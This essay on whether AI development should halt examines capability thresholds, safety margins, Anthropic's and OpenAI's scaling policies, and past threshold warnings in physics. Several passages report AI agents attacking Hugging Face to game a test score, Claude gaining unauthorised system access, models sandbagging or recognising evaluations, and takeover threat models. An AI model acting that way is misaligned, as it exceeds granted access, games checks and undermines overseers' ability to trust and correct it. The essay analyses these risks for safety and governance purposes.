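The reason for the low risk rating matters more to a threshold argument than the rating itself. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic plan if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.15%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out such a plan, and nothing else changes, the risk is 7.5%, fifty times higher. The first risk was low only because the model was unlikely to be capable enough, and developers are working to make models more capable. A low rating that depends on limited capability therefore applies only to the models of a particular date, in this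 case 15 July 2026, and gives no assurance about later ones.

Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much fuller access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Passing this threshold, which Anthropic set and has since revised, would mean that the main reason for reassurance, the models' limited capability, was already becoming weaker. It would not mean that the models had reached a critical level.

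The review found that nobody had demonstrated that alignment would hold in a more capable model, though none of this shows that it would fail. Ajeya Cotra explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that part of the difficulty is the lack of a settled method for measuring whether AIs might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests mean only that models were trained to do well on them.

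### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, apparently to learn how a test of their cyber abilities would score them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Amodei reads the incident as a warning about more capable swarms and describes the agents as acting like a fanatically devoted group that sacrificed individual members for its success. The incident partly supports his warning. The agents pursued aims nobody had intended, gained access nobody had meant to give them and got through real defences. Irreversible damage, the last step from capability to harm, was the only one that did not occur, and it is the step most likely to change as agents become more capable.

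But his argument assumes that the misalignment would stay the same as abilities grew. Agents pursuing a better score may not need to cause a catastrophe to get it, although these agents did attack targets unrelated to their task. Developers might also fix the problem before their models became more capable.

That possibility underlies the more hopeful reading, in which failures appear early, while they are still harmless enough to learn from. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the year's incidents. Anthropic also searched roughly 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each case, a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, but its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. This makes the cases weaker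 evidence of harmful aims.

The hopeful reading depends on developers noticing failures and correcting them, and the record on both is mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed some records, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, which is some reassurance, but the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

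Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, so it had learned of them in time but had not got rid of them.

The incidents are good evidence that some kinds of misalignment show up before they can do irreversible damage. They are weaker evidence about an AI that can conceal its aims, because people discover only the failures that were not hidden well enough. This problem is worse if models can tell when they are being tested.

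### Whether capability gives an AI power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that arguments of this kind confuse capability with power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that a very capable AI need not have much of it. An AI gets power largely when organisations put it to use, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades, as it did with electricity. People are slow to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A company would want to see an AI do well in less important jobs before trusting it with an important one. Meanwhile, people could audit the AI, restrict its access and build in ways to shut it off. Narayanan and Kapoor would put many of the defences against malicious users on the target's side. For example, a model may lack the information to distinguish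 a fraudster's request for an email from an honest one, but an email filter can still stop the fraud.

Jakub Kraus (2025) similarly argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that every obstacle facing Sable, the AI that takes over the world in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is also an opportunity to stop it. Better security could keep it from stealing a copy of itself, stricter biology laboratories could prevent it from starting a pandemic, and cheap AI monitors could check its messages for signs of a plot. Kraus also doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could quickly invent new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could learn much more than people do from existing data and simulations, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods might greatly speed up research, but not that they would make inventions such as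 microscopic self-replicating factories easy.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, and it is a reason not to infer a catastrophe directly from a test score. But there are good objections to how Narayanan and Kapoor apply it.

Slow adoption offers little protection inside AI companies, which use their own models almost immediately. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code when much of the economy had barely changed. Several of the routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's risk report, such as sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training of later models, start inside the company and do not require hospitals, banks or armies to adopt AI. An AI may also gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did.

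A record of reliability in small jobs is good evidence about an AI that makes honest mistakes, but much poorer evidence about one that behaves well to gain trust, as Yudkowsky illustrates with the ten-dollar loan. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as speculative. Their approach is therefore most convincing for accidents and ordinary misuse, and least convincing for deception, the danger that most worries people who want a halt.

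Defences have limits too. Carlsmith expects that people may need superhuman AIs to guard against other superhuman AIs. That defence fails if the guards join the attackers. Harms adds that even if most AIs are aligned, a single hostile one could hold humanity hostage with a weapon that is much easier to use than to stop. How serious this threat is depends on whether such weapons exist and whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and neither is known. Even if defences hold and AI spreads slowly through society, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, humans could still gradually lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

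How much the defences reduce the danger also depends on how far AI goes beyond the critical level. An AI just able to take over would need nearly everything to go right, so one more obstacle could stop it. An AI far above that level could fail at several things and still take over. Kraus shares Collier's doubt that there will be a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one too powerful to stop. Without a sharp break, developers could keep strengthening their defences as AI improved. They would lose much of that opportunity if AI research accelerated so fast that the next model was far above the critical level before anyone had learned from the last one.

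## Whether a dangerous level can be recognised before it is passed

Fermi's group could build their pile up to its critical level because they could tell from neutron counts when to stop. If tests can tell AI developers when to stop, they don't have to halt now. They can continue under a conditional rule, which is a promise to stop when a test gives a certain result. The blindness premise implies that such a rule would fail. Anthropic adopted the first rules of this kind in 2023, so by late 2026 there was some evidence about how they work in practice.

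### The parts of a conditional rule

A conditional rule has five parts. The rule about hacking in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example.

1. Risk scenario: a description of how the harm would happen. Someone uses a model to break into military or industrial systems.
2. Capability threshold: the ability that would make the scenario possible. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
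3. Test: a way to find out whether a model has the ability. OpenAI combines automated benchmarks with exercises led by experts.
4. Safety margin: the distance between the result that triggers the rule and the level at which the danger begins. OpenAI has a lower threshold, High, which gives some warning before a model reaches the one it calls Critical.
5. Required response: OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

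Developers can write a stopping rule without knowing exactly where the critical level lies, by naming an ability that a particular catastrophe would require and stopping when models gain it. For example, a model must be able to get out of its developer's computers before it can copy itself across the internet, so developers could agree to stop at the first model able to get out. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop in July 2026, when its agents broke out of their test environment. But a rule based on such an early ability may make developers stop long before there is any danger of catastrophe.

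The margin has to cover all the growth that can happen before anyone acts on the next test. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, and its developer tests every three months. A model that scores just below the trigger today could improve by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, before the next test, so the critical level must be at least 1.7 times the trigger. If models became dangerous once they could complete 100-hour tasks, the developer would have to stop development at a trigger of 59 hours or less.

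Two more things widen the margin. Developers need time to interpret a result and act on it, and a test may understate what a model can do. The full calculation is:

margin = 2^((time between tests + time to respond) ÷ doubling time) × understatement

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to respond | Possible understatement | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | none | none | 1.7 |
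| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | none | 2 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1 month | none | 3.4 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1 month | twofold | 6.7 |
| 2 months | 6 months | 1 month | twofold | 23 |

The final row matters most for recursive self-improvement. A margin of 6.7 would keep a developer safe while capability doubled every four months. If AI then sped up research and cut the doubling time to two months, the same developer could pass the critical level between two tests. Testing after a fixed amount of progress, instead of a fixed number of months, avoids most of this problem.

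People who have no idea where the critical level is can treat nothing above the level of today's models as safe. The calculation puts their trigger 1.7 times below that, at a level today's models have already passed, so their conditional rule would require them to stop now. The rule is therefore an alternative to halting now only for someone with evidence that the critical level is some distance above the present one.

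### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. The policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

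The commitment always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic had trouble with measurement within a year, and its page of updates to the policy lists several lapses from that period (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of a threshold. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to check for this buffer. Its techniques could not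 predict this with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. With a four-month doubling time, the longer interval alone raises the necessary margin from 1.7 to 2.8. Better tests could make up for this. If the extra time reduced the tests' possible understatement from twofold to 1.2-fold, it would offset the delay almost exactly. Anthropic also kept a requirement to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the methods. But without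 a stated buffer, outsiders could no longer check whether the margin was wide enough.

Two thresholds then proved hard to apply. One concerned biological weapons. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive trial with real laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies end.

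Anthropic dealt with the ambiguity by acting as if its models had passed the threshold, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. These mainly blocked dangerous requests and protected the models from theft. Precaution was fairly easy because the company considered the burden reasonable. The ambiguity did more damage to another purpose of the thresholds, which was to persuade governments and other companies to act, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case to present to them.

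The policy's other threshold, for AI research, applied from March 2025. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company would then have to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one.

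Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to pause. Protection against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for levels further ahead but kept all its existing ones. It replaced the old commitments with promises to report regularly on the overall risk from its models, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them.

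Anthropic gave three reasons: the ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that one company could probably not achieve alone. It also argued that pausing while others continued could leave the world less safe. Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold because doing so would have triggered very burdensome measures. Conditional rules in general put this pressure on the people who interpret the tests, and the pressure increases with how much the rule requires.

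Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change but later accepted it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. They also acknowledge a loss, since a pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. Their preference is reasonable as a judgement of the company's candour, but the episode is bad news for the threshold argument, because a stop rule can replace a halt only if someone will obey it.

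### A threshold that needed three definitions

Anthropic has continued to revise the threshold for AI research. In April it made clear that the rate of progress itself had to double, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not count. More productive researchers may still run short of chips or easy ideas. In version 3.4, released in July, Anthropic said the threshold would not be passed if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady, because that steady pace might well continue. The company added that the threshold, which it meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

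A model can currently pass the threshold in two ways. The first is to be capable of replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for progress to reach twice its earlier rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If software and computing power together used to bring a ninefold gain each year, they would now have to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

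The twofold line is hard to apply. METR's October estimate put the speed-up at Anthropic between 1.5 and 2.8 times, which leaves it unclear whether the line had been passed. METR's baseline was not exactly the one in the policy, but a closer match would not remove the uncertainty.

Passing the line would not necessarily stop development, either. Under version 3.4, current when Anthropic last updated the policy's page on 2 December 2026, the company promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if its own safeguards are worse than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

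Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down without such a promise. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay in release. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security by January. In his essay of the same date, he wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both statements are conditional rules of a sort, but the condition is the opinion of the company's leaders, and nobody outside the company can tell in advance what evidence would change it.

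### OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement

Under the much more definite rule in OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. "Critical" is OpenAI's own rating and doesn't mean that this level is known to be the point where danger begins.

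Either of two indicators is enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. The leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", should appear before research accelerates. The lagging indicator, which appears afterwards, is that AI brings about a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

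According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an AI safety forum, both indicators come too late. A company that waits for an AI to surpass the best human researchers has little time left to prepare. The lagging indicator, several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, allows even more to happen first. If "several months" means six, that is 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the rule applies, which the post rounds up to about three years. The figure assumes that the pace doesn't rise above fivefold.

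If software efficiency improved at five times the pace implied by Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time, it would double every 1.2 months and increase 32-fold in half a year. A rule that took effect only after that increase would need a margin of at least 32-fold.

Zvi Mowshowitz had already made this criticism of the first version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, where he wrote that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, because "if you get this wrong all could be lost". In OpenAI's defence, the lagging indicator can serve as a backstop if people miss the leading one. The lower threshold, High, should also be reached earlier. It applies when a model helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. But for self-improvement, reaching High requires OpenAI only to improve security, not to slow down.

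According to the post, nobody can measure the indicators either. OpenAI does not define a generation of models, explain how to compare one advance with another, or specify a number of months. Of the dangers OpenAI tracks, self-improvement was the only one that no outside organisation evaluated for GPT-5.5. The post's alternative is to halt when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by METR and judged by an independent body.

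That would be much clearer, and it would probably come earlier. It would also require tests that do not exist, and good tests of a dangerous ability become slower and more expensive as the ability grows. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Someone would have to pay people to do the tasks to find out how long they take, and a hundred tasks of two months each would take nearly 17 years of human work.

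### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

OpenAI has had to apply one of its Critical rules, for hacking rather than self-improvement. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so.

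The evidence was strong. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it also tested Astra on 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In exercises led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Unlike the biology tests, these tests left little room for argument, because an attack either works or it doesn't. However, a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the benchmark can measure.

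According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

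This is the best evidence so far that a company can recognise a dangerous ability before release and make real sacrifices because of it. OpenAI also acted when it could not rule the ability out, without waiting for proof. Still, the two-week pause was a response to the attack on Hugging Face, not to a test result. OpenAI itself decided which work could continue and when its safeguards were good enough.

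More importantly, the tests found the ability after Astra had acquired it. That was early enough for a danger that arises mainly when outsiders can use a model, but it would be too late if a model could do irreversible harm from inside the company. A rule against that second danger must trigger at least one training run before the critical level is reached, and nobody can be sure how much ability a single run will add.

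OpenAI concluded that it needed new rules. It was already rewriting its framework in August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

### Better rules

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might limit how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a certain amount of damage. Risk thresholds are more principled, because people care about harm and not about test scores, but they are harder to apply, because estimates of risk are unreliable. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

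Suppose society accepts at most a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from a model, and the model has a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. Then the chance that it can carry out a catastrophic plan must be no more than 0.001 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.7%. Better safeguards would allow a more capable model, which seems right. But no existing test can distinguish a 0.7% chance from a 3% chance.

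In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally did not state how much risk they would tolerate, or at what level of capability they would pause.

A different repair is to let development continue only when there is good evidence that it is safe. An ambiguous test result would then stop development, whereas a rule to stop when a test shows danger would let it continue. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024, when it began to require an argument that its models were far enough from each threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's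 ideal is the safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though it admits that AI is harder to predict.

This repair would have made a large difference to the biology threshold, where the evidence was ambiguous for a long time. It also makes a conditional rule more like a halt. If, as Ralston believes, nobody can yet show that a more powerful model would be safe, strictly requiring evidence of safety would stop development today. The remaining dispute is over how good the evidence has to be.

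Other proposals would make the level easier to recognise in advance. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Slower progress makes every test more useful. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, a developer who tests every six months and takes a month to respond would need a margin of 1.8 instead of 3.4. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would require a way to measure abilities in which AIs may surpass their examiners.

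### Why tests can mislead

Passing a test is good evidence that a model has an ability, unless it has memorised the answers, but failing one is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had not let models reason step by step before answering, or had not given them several attempts and counted the best. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single try has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty independent tries, and a hacker who can see whether an attack has worked may be willing to try that many times.

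Developers also keep finding ways to make a model more capable after training, for instance by giving it better tools, so a test result can go out of date even though the model itself has not changed.

A model might also fail tests on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging, and OpenAI defines it as an ability and tendency to respond very differently in tests than under real conditions. Its framework proposes either finding test methods that overcome the problem or assuming that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be. The second option is a kind of safety margin, but a developer has to suspect sandbagging before adding it.

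Testing a model's aims is harder, because a misaligned model can pass by behaving well whenever it thinks it is being watched. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure is worrying, but evaluators also need to know how often models suspect a test during real use. Considering that a task might be a test is weaker than believing it is one, and a model that is equally suspicious during ordinary work cannot use its suspicion to tell tests from real tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it does not suspect a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 4% of tests and 10% of real tasks, so the tests will somewhat understate the problem. If it is suspicious in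 only 5% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 95% of them, and the tests will miss almost all of the problem.

OpenAI's results for Astra raise the same question. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company built traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be, but a model that recognised the traps would also have scored zero.

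### Which errors favour a halt

Money and effort can reduce the problems of infrequent tests, poor prompting and benchmarks that are too easy, and a safety margin can cover what remains. These problems are therefore reasons for better tests. Ambiguous results are too, as long as developers treat the model as having passed the threshold and can afford the response.

A safety margin cannot be set to cover an error of unknown size. Such errors can come from a missing-piece threshold, which a model could pass in a single training run, or from concealment. A model that hides its abilities or aims probably gets better at hiding them as it becomes more capable, so tests would be least reliable when the danger was greatest, and more tests of the same kind would mostly add false confidence. Anyone who thinks such errors are likely has good reason to stop well short of the dangerous level, and perhaps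 to stop now, unless researchers find a different kind of test, such as a reliable way to read a model's aims from its inner workings.

Broken promises are a separate problem. They are a reason to distrust any voluntary rule, including a voluntary halt, because a company that can rewrite a threshold can also resume training. This is an argument for outside enforcement of either a halt or a threshold.

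The blindness premise is therefore much more plausible for some dangers than for others. For hacking, OpenAI took 25 days to get from the first serious doubt to a firm finding. For biological weapons, Anthropic was still uncertain after an extensive laboratory trial. Anthropic also changed or clarified its definition of dangerous self-improvement three times between February and July 2026. There is no settled test for hidden aims, and full RSI would leave people less time to invent one.

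## How threshold warnings fared in other technologies

Scientists working on earlier technologies also faced levels that might be catastrophic to pass. Fermi's group could approach such a level step by step with Chicago Pile-1 while watching an instrument, but in several other cases this was impossible. Scientists had to decide from theory or indirect evidence, or hold back because they had too little of either. The outcome depended largely on whether they could check the warning without running the risk.

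### Ignition of the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might set off nuclear reactions in the air. If two nitrogen nuclei collide fast enough, they can react and release energy, which heats the surrounding air and could make more nuclei react. The alleged threshold was the temperature at which this process would sustain itself and burn through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

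In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller (1946) examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hot air can keep burning only if its reactions produce energy faster than the energy escapes. The nuclei pass much of their energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and because air is transparent to this radiation, it escapes without heating anything nearby. The report calls the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the safety factor. The burning dies out when this factor is above 1 and spreads when it is below 1, the reverse of how k works in a uranium pile.

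Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so Konopinski and colleagues adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". For example, they assumed each nucleus had a target area of 2 barns (a barn is the unit of area physicists use for nuclear collisions). In earlier experiments that fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen, the target area had peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

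Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. The bombs then under consideration could not heat enough air to that temperature. In a fireball big enough to do so, the radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

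The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959. In her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of ignition was more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. If she reported him correctly, three in a million was a limit on acceptable risk, though people often cite it as the physicists' estimate. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, that limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The 1946 report gives no probability. When the story resurfaced in the 1970s, Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, replied that ignition was impossible, not just unlikely.

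Nobody halted the bomb project over the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A halt might have let Germany build the bomb first, whereas calculating the risk took only a few physicists' time. But the 1946 report on the risk came a year after the first test. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at that test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He was trying to show that hydrogen bombs would not ignite the air either, so he had a reason to stress that the earlier risk was greater.

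The report includes a caveat about "the distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself, and a call for more research. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, had raised a similar doubt a few months earlier, before an underwater bomb test. He wrote that even the best human intellect lacks the imagination to foresee what might happen far into new territory.

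Later work made ignition look even more remote. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory in California, calculated that the oceans could explode only if seawater had twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off. A critical level may therefore exist for an ocean with that much deuterium, but nobody was anywhere near it, so nearness was the premise that failed most clearly of the five.

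### Colliders and the reliability of a safety argument

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that collisions at a high enough energy would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet, a clump of unusual matter that might turn every nucleus it touched into more of the same. They also feared that a collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, starting a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in it.

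Robert Jaffe and colleagues (2000) examined these fears in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the scenarios and saw no reason to delay the collider. Part of their evidence was that the Moon and stars have survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, fast particles from space, many with far more energy than any collider can produce.

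The comparison with the Moon is not exact, because what a cosmic ray makes when it hits the Moon flies on at great speed, while a head-on collision in a machine can leave debris moving slowly enough to do more harm. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any dangerous strangelets made this way would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them. The physicists calculated from the rate at which stars explode that the risk was less than two in a billion per year of operation. They called RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but conceded that somebody could always invent a special hypothesis to get around the argument.

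Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, objected to the way people read such numbers. A calculated probability is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. To get the actual chance, one must add the possibility that the argument is wrong. Where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

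Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Calculating a much lower figure would barely change this. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and using that number in the formula would still give a risk of about one in a million.

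A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. The strangelet calculation has about thirty steps, and a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake at each would add up to 0.3%. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even in a universe where planets often blow up, every observer would be on a planet that had not. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

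Ord and colleagues thought the best remedy was to have several independent arguments. They praised *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), which examined whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could make dangerous black holes. Its safety case rests on three arguments and fails only if all three are wrong. First, black holes that small should evaporate at once. Second, if they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and then those made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth long ago. Third, if they were stable, uncharged and able to consume the Earth quickly, they would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser, well before those stars reached the ages astronomers observe.

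Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think this settled the question. Suppose people would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be confident that it was.

That is a fair criticism of how confidently physicists dismissed the risk, but it does not show that colliders were dangerous. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless either, but that is no reason to avoid dropping it. According to the paper, without a plausible mechanism for harm, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world. Colliders did have proposed mechanisms, so they deserved the extra checking. Both machines went ahead without a halt, and no disaster followed.

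### Nuclear winter

Both warnings concerned a process that would either sustain itself or die out, so a critical level made sense. Nuclear winter is different because the danger comes from smoke, which people can add in any amount.

*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) used models developed for volcanic eruptions to estimate how a nuclear war would affect the climate. It estimated that in many wars of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust would cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal and bring land temperatures below freezing, and that even a war of 100 megatons could have severe effects. Carl Sagan, one of the group, used this result to argue in *Foreign Affairs* (1983) that the nuclear powers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. He put this threshold at fewer than 1,000 weapons worldwide, as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985)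 reported. A thousand weapons of 100 kilotons each add up to 100 megatons, the size of the smaller war that Turco and colleagues considered.

Nobody could test the claim without a war, so the dispute was about models. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a fierce debate that lasted for the rest of the decade. The 1983 model had one dimension, height, and left out the oceans. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) used a global model in which heat stored in the oceans reduced the cooling. They expected weather closer to autumn than to deep winter and found no sharp threshold.

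There might not be a threshold amount of smoke. In the simplest model of absorption, a layer of smoke that lets through 37% of sunlight lets through 14% when doubled and 5% when tripled. More smoke is worse, but there is no amount at which the light suddenly drops. Crops might still fail below a certain temperature, but that temperature varies by crop and smoke would spread unevenly, which would blur any threshold.

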